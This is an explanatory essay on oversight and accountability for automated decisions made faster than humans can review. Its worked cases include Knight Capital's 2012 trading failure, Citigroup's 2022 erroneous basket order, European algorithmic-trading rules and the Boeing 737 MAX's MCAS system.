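# Accountability and oversight for on-device automated decisions faster than human review

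## Why fast local decisions are hard to oversee

Many new cars have automatic emergency braking. Cameras or radar measure the distance to objects ahead, and if a computer in the car calculates that a collision is coming, it applies the brakes without waiting for the driver. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second and, on a dry road, needs roughly 12 metres to stop once braking starts. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, braking must start within the first 8 metres, a little under 0.6 seconds, for the car to stop in time. A driver who takes a full second to react hits the pedestrian at about 35 kilometres an hour.

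The braking command is an *on-device decision*, one that the equipment computes and carries out itself, without waiting for a remote server or a person. The 0.6 seconds is its *time budget*, the time between a device receiving its input and the last moment when a different action could change the outcome. Trading servers, aircraft, insulin pumps, phones and the inverters that connect solar panels to the electricity grid all make on-device decisions. Some of this equipment uses machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples, but much of it runs ordinary software in which programmers wrote every rule.

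Traditionally, a *supervising human* oversees such equipment. This is a person whom law or design expects to watch an automated system and step in, as a pilot does with an autopilot or a driver with cruise control. For this to work, the person must have time to act, be able to attend to each decision that matters, and be able to see what the machine is doing. With on-device decisions, at least one of these conditions is often not met.

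### Time, number and visibility

Speed is the most obvious obstacle. A person waiting to press a button when a light comes on needs about a quarter of a second to react. Understanding an unexpected situation takes longer. Drivers commonly need 1 to 1.5 seconds to brake for something unexpected and several seconds to take back control from an automated system, and aircraft designers have to assume a reaction time for pilots too. The table compares the times of typical device decisions with the simple button-press reaction. Its figures are round because devices of the same kind differ widely.

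| Decision | Rough time scale | Compared with a simple human reaction (0.25 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A trading server sends or cancels an order | 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) | 25,000 times shorter |
| A solar inverter disconnects from a disturbed grid | Tens of milliseconds (thousandths of a second) | About 10 times shorter |
| A car brakes for the pedestrian in the example | 0.6 seconds | About twice as long, but too short for most surprised drivers |
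| An insulin pump sets its next dose | 5 minutes | 1,200 times longer |

A person would have plenty of time to check any one of the pump's doses, but there are too many decisions to review. The pump makes one every five minutes, or 288 a day, many of them while the patient is asleep. A manufacturer with a million pumps in use would have 288 million decisions to review each day. At ten seconds per decision, that would take 100,000 reviewers working eight hours a day. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, an early philosophical paper on learning machines, gave the similar example of a controller for sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building, which handles too many variables, too quickly, for anyone to control it in real time. He added that supervision can fail for economic reasons alone. A machine that reads biopsies in places with no pathologist would be unnecessary if a pathologist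 were there to check it.

The last obstacle is that outsiders cannot see the decision. It happens inside the device, and the sensor readings behind it may be gone a moment later. An injured person, a regulator or a judge sees only the result, such as a braking car or a dark street, and has to infer how the device reached its decision. If the device keeps a record, the manufacturer often holds it, and a phone's owner may have good reasons to keep outsiders from seeing it. More staff would help with the number of decisions but not with their speed. Better records would let outsiders examine a decision, but only after it had taken effect.

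### Before, during and after use

People can still oversee a fast decision before or after it is made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) divides the governance of AI systems into design time, run time and review time, and this division suits any automated device.

Engineers can build in a *pre-set limit*, a bound that people fix in advance and the device enforces on its own actions, such as a maximum order size or dose. The limit works at machine speed because someone has already made the judgment, but it is crude because that person has to foresee what might go wrong. Testing helps with this, as does *certification*, a formal finding, before or during use, that a product or its maker meets set requirements. A public authority can certify the design before sale (*type approval*), or the maker can declare that the product meets the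 rules, with the authority checking only afterwards (*self-certification*). Either process can draw on a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Certification covers only what its requirements describe. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives an example from aviation. Under American certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it leaves the pilot a specified time to take over. The certificate covers the software, but nothing certifies the combination of software and startled pilot that flies the aircraft during the takeover.

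During use, the supervising human can correct the device or stop it. Afterwards, oversight relies mainly on the *log*, a time-stamped record of what a system sensed, decided and did. Investigators, courts and auditors all use logs. An *audit* is an examination of a system, its records or its maker's procedures against stated requirements. *In-service monitoring*, the collection and reporting of a product's performance after sale, combines many such records to warn of the next failure.

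*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for AI, with three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person stops or changes a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, people study many outputs and redesign the system. In compliance oversight, officials enforce rules and contracts. The paper's measure of success for all three is whether harms become rarer and less severe. By that measure, a person who sits beside a machine but cannot affect it contributes nothing, and the braking car has almost no real-time oversight.

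### How well people supervise automation

Legislators nonetheless keep turning to human supervision of systems in use. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Research on how well people do this is discouraging, though less uniformly so than critics of human oversight sometimes suggest.

Much of the research concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the experimenters had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the readers' confidence, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Readers at every level of experience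 rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Because each reader served as their own comparison, the effect is hard to attribute to differences between readers. It may not be as large in a clinic, where readers would soon learn that a tool was wrong in three cases out of ten.

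Warning people that a system is unreliable does not reliably stop them from following its incorrect advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed such advice even after a warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work or when they already viewed AI favourably.

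Other groups did better. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a small pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but mostly on their own judgment. The dermatologists were judging images in their own field, so they may have had more knowledge to check the advice against.

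*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining them improved results when the AI was no better than the person but worsened them when the AI was better. This is a problem for overseeing fast devices, because designers usually automate the decisions that machines make better than people.

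Nearly all these participants had a still image or a written case in front of them and time to think. Watching a reliable machine for hours is a different task, and people are bad at it because their attention declines, which psychologists call *vigilance decrement*. Htin recounts in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the pilots of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 had minutes to notice a malfunction in the automatic throttle in 2021, but failed to monitor their engine instruments and could not recover when the autopilot disengaged. Htin recommends "friction", steps that force a person to slow down and reason before accepting a machine's output. Such steps are sensible for a judge reading a risk score, but a driver with half a second to react has no time for them.

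Oversight can work when the person knows something the machine does not, can detect the error and has an effective way to intervene. Without those conditions, it becomes nominal. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the power to prevent it. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean advertising a "human in the loop" without saying what that human does. They also point to a legal incentive. Some European data-protection rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding a person, even one who does nothing, can stop those rights from applying.

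### Explanation, compensation and blame

If nobody could have stepped in, it is less obvious who should answer for the result, partly because "answering" can mean explaining what the device did and why, compensating the person harmed, or being blamed. Blame is a judgment that someone acted wrongly and deserves censure or punishment. A manufacturer can owe money without deserving blame, and an engineer who did nothing wrong may be the only person able to explain the failure.

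Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) note in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some liability to compensate requires only a fairly simple causal link to the harm, while criminal responsibility typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The clearest case of the lower legal threshold is *strict liability*, a duty to compensate for harm without proof that anyone was careless.

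Negligence lies in between, since the injured person has to show a lack of reasonable care. American courts often test this with the Learned Hand formula, B < P × L. Someone is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) was smaller than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If a $100 safeguard would have removed a 1% chance of a $50,000 loss, leaving it out was negligent, because the expected loss was $500. Htin observes that the formula fails when a human supervisor's task exceeds human abilities, because the burden of checking becomes practically infinite and failing to check is never negligent. He still prefers negligence to strict liability, which he thinks would discourage innovation and suits products that never change after sale. He proposes looking for carelessness in how the developer tested the system and how the company using it designed the human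 role. For a device that has half a second to decide, that seems the right place to look under either rule.

Blame is harder to place when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias began from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, control passes from maker to user through the operating manual, which states what the machine will do. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user was never told, even implicitly, to expect that. When a machine keeps learning, neither the maker nor the user can predict its behaviour, so Matthias concluded that sometimes nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible. This is the *responsibility gap*, a situation in which a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the usual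 conditions for blame. Victims could still be compensated, since society already shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault through taxes and insurance.

Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap depends on a machine's ability to learn, so speed alone does not create the gap. He held that errors in a conventional program are always the programmer's, because a programmer can inspect and correct every line. A trading server or an inverter with fixed rules therefore poses a problem of supervision and evidence, but by his account someone is still to blame for its errors.

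Even for learning machines, critics reply that responsibility can attach to the earlier choice to deploy. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control at the moment of the crash, but she is responsible because she knew the risk, weighed it and chose to drive. By the same reasoning, anyone who deploys an autonomous system knowing what could go wrong accepts responsibility for it. Wood (2024) similarly argues that in almost all cases someone is plainly responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon. Lauwaert and Oimann concede that a responsibility gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

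This reply seems broadly right but too quick to identify who is responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann regard the user as the most obvious culprit, including the occupant of a self-driving car. But the driver with epilepsy knows of a specific danger and could have taken the bus, whereas the occupant knows only that self-driving cars sometimes crash, as other cars do. The manufacturer is much more like the driver with epilepsy, because it has the test results and sets the limits.

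Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who has limited control over a system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a critical tank, and the operators were misled because they had inferred the level from another tank. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and an alarm signalled that control had passed to the pilots. More alarms followed within seconds, and the pilots had four minutes and twenty seconds to respond before the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people. American coverage focused on their confusion and gave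 much less attention to the fact that Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

Her most recent example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the automatic braking that might have prevented the death was switched off. Within days, the police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but the safety driver could be charged. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the driver, who had been streaming a television programme, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

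Elish chose these accidents to illustrate a mechanism, so they don't show how common it is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and by the time the story broke, months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. Slow, technical investigation seems to protect operators from reflexive blame, which is a reason to keep good logs.

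### Control at a distance

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a way to test whether people control a system that nobody is operating. They propose two necessary conditions for *meaningful human control*, a phrase taken from the debate on autonomous weapons, and also apply these conditions to cars.

The condition called *tracking* requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in a situation and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if those facts were different. Good test results do not establish tracking. For example, one image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly, but it was responding to snow in the background and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. People can satisfy the condition partly by changing the system's surroundings. A car that cannot cope with cyclists might still be under control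 on a road that has none.

*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them accountable for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to choose responsibly at the moment of the accident, so we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. Similarly, an airline pilot normally defers to an automatic collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. The pilot is responsible for having checked beforehand that the system would allow the right action. If the pilot could not have known of a fault, responsibility moves back to the designers or inspectors.

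One person needs both kinds of understanding, and organisations fail to ensure this. Programmers may know a system's weaknesses and assume that the user will allow for them, while users accept that they are in charge and overestimate the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count that as a real responsibility gap, and it can arise with any kind of software. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), for example, still uses their framework. The framework gives no numbers, and people who disagree about which reasons matter will disagree about whether a system tracks them. Its great merit for fast devices is that it allows people to have genuine control over an act without exercising that control close to the time of the act.

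### Devices that cross borders

Even a duty assigned to the right party needs a court or regulator able to enforce it. A state's power to make rules comes from its authority over a territory and the people in it, and its inspectors, police and courts can generally use force only there, unless another state agrees to help. This makes it hard to oversee a device sold worldwide. Engineers in one country may write the software, the device may injure someone in a second, and the log may sit on a server in a third. The court with the best claim to hear the case would then have little power to obtain the evidence. The rules also conflict. Htin describes a California proposal that would require human approval before AI acts in critical infrastructure, and a Texas statute that shields developers who follow a recognised risk-management framework. Read literally, a requirement for approval before each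 action would rule out any device that has to act within ten milliseconds, while the Texas statute would let the same device stay on sale and shield its developer if there were records showing that the developer had followed such a framework.

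## Knight Capital and the limits built into trading systems

Stock markets were among the first places where machines made costly decisions faster than anyone could review them, and regulators there rely heavily on pre-set limits. One of the best-documented failures happened at Knight Capital Americas, a New Jersey broker-dealer, which is a firm that trades shares both for customers and for itself. In 2012, Knight's trading made up about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. On 1 August that year, its software, which did not use machine learning, bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that neither Knight nor its customers wanted.

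The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

### One server out of eight

Knight's order router, SMARS, received a customer's order (the "parent") and split it into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. To fill a parent order for 1,000 shares, it might send child orders for 100 shares at a time, and it needed a running count of the shares filled so that it would stop at 1,000. An old function in the router, Power Peg, kept such a count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer stop sending child orders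 when the parent order was full.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. It wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the old flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copying the new code to the router's eight servers missed one of them. Nobody noticed, because Knight did not have a second technician check the work and had no written procedure requiring such a check. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers but activated Power Peg on the eighth.

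The first signs were emails that an internal system began sending to a group of staff at about 8:01 a.m., after some customers had sent orders for early trading. The emails reported an error described as "Power Peg disabled", and the system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived.

In the first 45 minutes of trading, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It also had a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, having sold shares it did not own and would need to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The trades also helped some other investors and hurt others. In 37 of the stocks, the price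 moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The trades accumulated in an account that held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades came from. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

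Nobody could have reviewed Knight's orders one by one, but staff had time to stop the failure. They had an hour and a half of warnings, followed by 45 minutes of trading. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. With that guidance, they could have disconnected the router before they understood the fault.

### What a limit would have changed

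Knight's long and short positions together came to $6.65 billion. If they grew evenly over 45 minutes, they grew by about $2.5 million a second. A $50 million limit, enforced by the software at the point where orders left for the market, would have stopped the router after about 20 seconds. If a person had needed five minutes to review the situation and stop the router, the positions would have reached about $740 million. The table adds a rough estimate of the loss, assuming that each dollar of unwanted shares cost Knight about 7 cents, the average across the whole loss.

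| What stops the router | Time after the start | Unwanted positions | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $2 million limit | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| A $50 million limit | 20 seconds | $50 million | $3.5 million |
| A five-minute human review | 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| Knight's staff, in fact | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

Both assumptions are approximate. Trading is usually heaviest just after the opening, so the positions probably grew faster at first. Small positions are also easier to sell without moving the price, so the estimated losses in the first two rows are probably too high. The comparison would still hold if both assumptions were far off.

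Knight had assigned a $2 million limit to the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but had not connected the account to any control that could stop orders. The firm knew how to build such a control, because some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

A limit also has to measure the right quantity. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits that ignored orders still waiting in the market, although those orders could become trades at any moment. A dollar limit is also poorly suited to catching this fault. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which could have caught the error as soon as the router sent more shares than a customer had ordered, whatever their dollar value.

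### Who has to control the limits

Knight was already legally required to have such controls. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), and most of it applied from July 2011. The rule requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, are duplicates, or have an implausible price or size. The controls must cover customers' orders as well as the broker's own.

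SEC staff explain in guidance on the rule that, with limited exceptions, brokers must keep the controls under their "direct and exclusive control". Otherwise, customers could raise their own limits, which would make the limits ineffective. Some brokers have given this control away. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, describes firms that let a trading venue set their financial limits or did not understand how a supplier's controls worked.

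The broker must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. This achieved little at Knight, where the chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure, after receiving a report that included certifications from eight senior employees. The certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC treated this as a violation, though it accepted that the wording was a drafting error.

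Better wording would not have helped, because in the reviews behind the certificate, staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or noticed that the monitoring tool could not stop an order. They had reason to look for such problems after October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used leftover test data to generate live price quotes and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not check whether others could also send erroneous orders. One case cannot show that executive certification is useless, since having to sign may lead other executives to ask harder questions, but certification gives the public no more assurance than the review it is based on.

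The case against Knight was the first the SEC brought under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its trading loss, and had to hire an independent consultant to examine its controls. The order does not name the technician who missed the eighth server. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking a procedure that would have caught the mistake, so the technician did not become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

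The rule requires a broker's controls to be "reasonably designed", a standard that resembles the negligence test, so it does not make the broker liable for every faulty order. Under the Learned Hand formula, a second technician's check was clearly worth doing. If it cost $100 in working time, it only had to reduce the chance of losing $460 million by more than one in 4.6 million. The router ran a conventional program, so there is no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense.

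### The European version

The European Union has a similar regulation, RTS 6, which sets technical standards for algorithmic trading under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets. Firms must enforce several limits before any order reaches an exchange. Price collars reject orders priced too far from the market. Other limits cap the value and volume of an order and the number of messages a firm can send. An execution throttle caps the number of times a strategy can repeat. Once a strategy reaches that cap, the system switches it off until a designated person restarts it. Nobody approves the individual trades, but a person has to decide whether trading should resume, when there is time for human judgment.

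RTS 6 also requires a *kill function*, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. It cannot undo completed trades, and it would have helped Knight only if staff had also stopped the router, which kept sending new orders.

European firms carry out an annual self-assessment in place of the chief executive's certificate. The risk management department has primary responsibility for it, internal auditors review it where a firm has them, and senior management approves it. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) asks firms to state whether they comply with each article of RTS 6. That would make it harder to rely on a general phrase such as "processes", but it would not by itself have led Knight's reviewers to consider that a router might malfunction.

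### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Ten years later, an error at Citigroup's London trading firm tested several kinds of control on a single order. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British financial markets, gives a minute-by-minute account in its *Final Notice* (2024).

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket worth $444 billion, with orders for 349 stocks in 13 countries. The trader then checked the field that normally showed the basket's value. A data feed was down that morning, so the system multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of minus one and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale.

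A pop-up window then showed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some concerned *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override, but most concerned *soft blocks*, which a trader can. The basket also triggered a soft block on its total value, but the message did not show the total because of the missing data. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click. A final confirmation window showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

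The hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion, and a trading system further along rejected another seven, worth $7 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell in small portions over the rest of the day. While it was selling, other automatic controls suspended 242 orders. The trader noticed an unexpected position in a risk report at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 9:10, about 14 minutes after the selling began. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A broad index of European shares had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

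During those 14 minutes, the algorithm sold about $1.7 million of shares a second, not far below Knight's rate. It still sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received, because it was designed to spread the selling over a day. The gradual pace gave a person time to find the mistake, but the staff monitoring the orders did not find it. The team that normally watched internal trades was on scheduled leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate any of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A separate monitoring team reported the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Its system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of British banks and large investment firms.

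Pre-set limits worked well in this case, but only when a trader could not override them and someone had set them sensibly. The hard limit for a single stock was $2 billion, which the FCA considered too high to be effective. Another control suspended trading in a stock when its price had moved by 15%. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020 because of the turbulence at the start of the pandemic, and did not review it again until after the error. High limits are attractive to firms because every false alarm interrupts legitimate business, whereas a serious error may not happen for years.

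Citigroup had never introduced the most important limit in London, a hard limit on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. That was almost 70 times the intended trade, but it would still have stopped the whole basket, only because it applied before the algorithm divided the order. A $4 billion limit on completed sales would not have been triggered that morning, because the algorithm had sold only $1.4 billion.

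The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, together more than the trading loss. Both regulators acknowledged the trader's mistake but penalised the firm for its controls. The PRA considered the failings more serious because both it and the firm's own risk and compliance staff had repeatedly raised the poor state of the trading controls since 2018. It also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following an order through all of them. Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup had added the missing limit in London, cut the limit for a single stock to $250 million and restored the 5% threshold, all of which it could have done before the error.

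### Clocks that agree

Investigators need to know the order of events to work out what caused what. This is fairly simple within one firm, but harder across a market, where exchanges and brokers use different clocks. Suppose an exchange records a sale at 400 microseconds after 9:30 and a broker records an order at 350 microseconds. The order appears to have come first, but if either clock is wrong by more than 50 microseconds, the sale may have come first and prompted the order.

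European law therefore requires exchanges and the firms trading on them to synchronise their clocks with Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international standard. According to WatersTechnology's *ESMA's 'Final Countdown' to MiFID 2 Targets Time Synch, Data Disaggregation*, ESMA's proposal for the original technical standard, RTS 25, allowed clocks to diverge from UTC by up to 100 microseconds. Two compliant clocks could then differ by up to 200 microseconds if one ran fast and the other slow. A trading server that sends or cancels an order in 10 microseconds could do so 20 times in that interval. Logs with clocks this accurate can show which of two firms acted first when they acted a millisecond apart, but they cannot settle every dispute between the fastest traders.

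A new regulation replaced RTS 25 from 2 March 2026, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* (2025). The European Commission (2025) explains in the regulation that the required accuracy should depend on the kind of trading. A venue may receive several thousand orders a second, while deals agreed by telephone need less precision because several are unlikely to happen at the same instant. Firms must also document where in their systems they apply the time stamp and show that this point stays the same. Otherwise one firm might record when an order left its server and another when its software created the order, and their logs would not be comparable even with perfect clocks. Blackout investigators depend on time-stamped recordings from power grids for much the same reason.

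The United States also decided to collect the records in one place. In July 2012, three weeks before Knight's failure, the SEC adopted a rule requiring the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that follows orders for American shares and options from their creation to their execution or cancellation. Brokers that report to it must generally keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official American time. The database is useful to investigators, but it took years to build and met strong opposition over its cost and the personal information it held about investors. In February 2025 the SEC exempted firms from reporting customers' names, addresses and years of birth. That July, a federal appeals court set aside the SEC's arrangement for dividing the costs between exchanges and brokers.

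### What European supervisors found, and what they ask of AI

In 2024 ESMA and national regulators followed up on the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets by examining how firms were using pre-trade limits. They found that most firms had such limits, but that the ways firms set and governed them were "often divergent and not always robust". ESMA responded in February 2026 with a briefing that gives non-binding guidance. The briefing also covers testing and outsourcing, where national supervision had diverged too.

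Some of the disagreement concerned what the rules apply to. Firms must test each trading strategy, but RTS 6 does not define a strategy, so a firm could treat its trading in many shares and on many exchanges as one strategy, or claim to have thousands. ESMA rejects the argument that a firm does no algorithmic trading if a trader approves each order before it is sent. The rules still cover an order if a computer has determined its timing, price or quantity. This avoids the loophole that Wilson and colleagues identified in European data-protection law.

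ESMA's guidance on limits reads like a response to Citigroup and Knight. Firms must have hard blocks, and traders must not be able to override them, even with someone else's consent, unless the limit has first been thoroughly reviewed. ESMA also recommends soft blocks and suggests that overriding one should take some effort, such as retyping the order. The London trader needed only one click, and retyping the order might have exposed the mistake. ESMA also expects firms to compare the combined size of all child orders with the parent order, so that an algorithm cannot get stuck in a loop. Knight's router lacked essentially this check in 2012, and European regulators still thought it necessary to explain it more than 13 years later.

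Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, but ESMA asks firms to cover their use of it in the annual self-assessment and to be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. The law firm CMS points out in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that many AI tools may not be explainable in this way. The EU's AI Act does not currently include trading among the high-risk uses that carry the strictest duties, although the list is reviewed every year.

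Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change, and ESMA says they should consider retesting when they retrain a machine-learning component. ESMA's most specific concern is that a firm may make many small adjustments, none of which seems important enough to test, and end up with an algorithm that behaves quite differently from the one it tested. Knight made a similar mistake with ordinary software in 2005, when it moved one function and did not retest the code that depended on it.

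Limits applied as orders leave the firm are less vulnerable to this problem, because they do not depend on how the algorithm reached its decision. A $50 million limit stops a learning system just as it stops a faulty router. However, an algorithm that learned to mislead other traders by placing ordinary-sized orders and quickly cancelling them could stay within every limit on price and value. To catch this behaviour, supervisors need the logs and some understanding of the strategy behind the orders.

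### Orders from abroad

A trader in one country can send orders to an exchange in another within milliseconds, and the exchange's regulator may have no authority over that trader. American and European rules deal with this by regulating the firm that provides access to the exchange. Under Rule 15c3-5, a foreign fund that trades on an American exchange through a broker's connection is subject to limits that the broker controls. In the EU, a firm that gives clients direct electronic access must apply its own limits to their orders, separate from any that the clients use. If the client is not an investment firm subject to MiFID II, ESMA considers the access provider solely responsible for the client's compliance. An EU firm that uses an algorithm from a supplier outside the EU remains responsible for it, and its contract with the supplier must let it suspend the algorithm without the supplier's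 consent.

Regulators can enforce these duties because the access provider is within their territory and could lose its licence. They can also require a limit on the foreign trader's orders without obtaining the trader's source code. The weakness is that this approach depends on the access provider. If it sets a generous limit for a valuable client, the regulator can punish the provider but may have no power over the client.

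Erroneous orders from Citigroup's London firm resulted in sales in 13 countries, none of them the United Kingdom, yet the two British regulators could investigate and fine the firm because it operated in London under their supervision. Germany's regulator, BaFin, reported in *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) that it had fined Citigroup's German company €12,975,000 for lacking effective limits and controls against erroneous orders. Banking Dive, a trade publication, connects that fine to the same 2022 crash. Regulators in two countries could therefore penalise Citigroup over one morning's trading, each by fining a company in its own jurisdiction.

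## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification that relied on pilots

Aviation authorities examine each aircraft design before airlines may fly it, because a failure can kill everyone on board. This form of type approval did not prevent two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of a long-serving airliner. Boeing had added a flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could lower the nose without a command from the pilots. In each crash, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, a false reading from one sensor caused MCAS to lower the nose repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people. MCAS was conventional software and worked as Boeing had specified, but Boeing had relied on pilots to correct a false activation within seconds.

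### How MCAS worked

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle is too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack was already high. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, investigated the first crash, and its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) gives two reasons for adding MCAS. American rules did not allow the controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the previous model that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

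MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle helps hold the nose up or down. Pilots call this trimming. MCAS worked only when they were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack rose above a threshold, MCAS turned the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second to lower the nose. When the reading fell again, it turned the stabiliser back. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but this also reset it. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS lowered the nose again.

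On earlier 737s, a pilot could also stop nose-down trim by pulling back on the control column. Boeing designed the MAX to disable this feature while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight-control computers, but only one computer ran MCAS on each flight. That computer used the sensor on its own side and did not compare its reading with the other sensor's.

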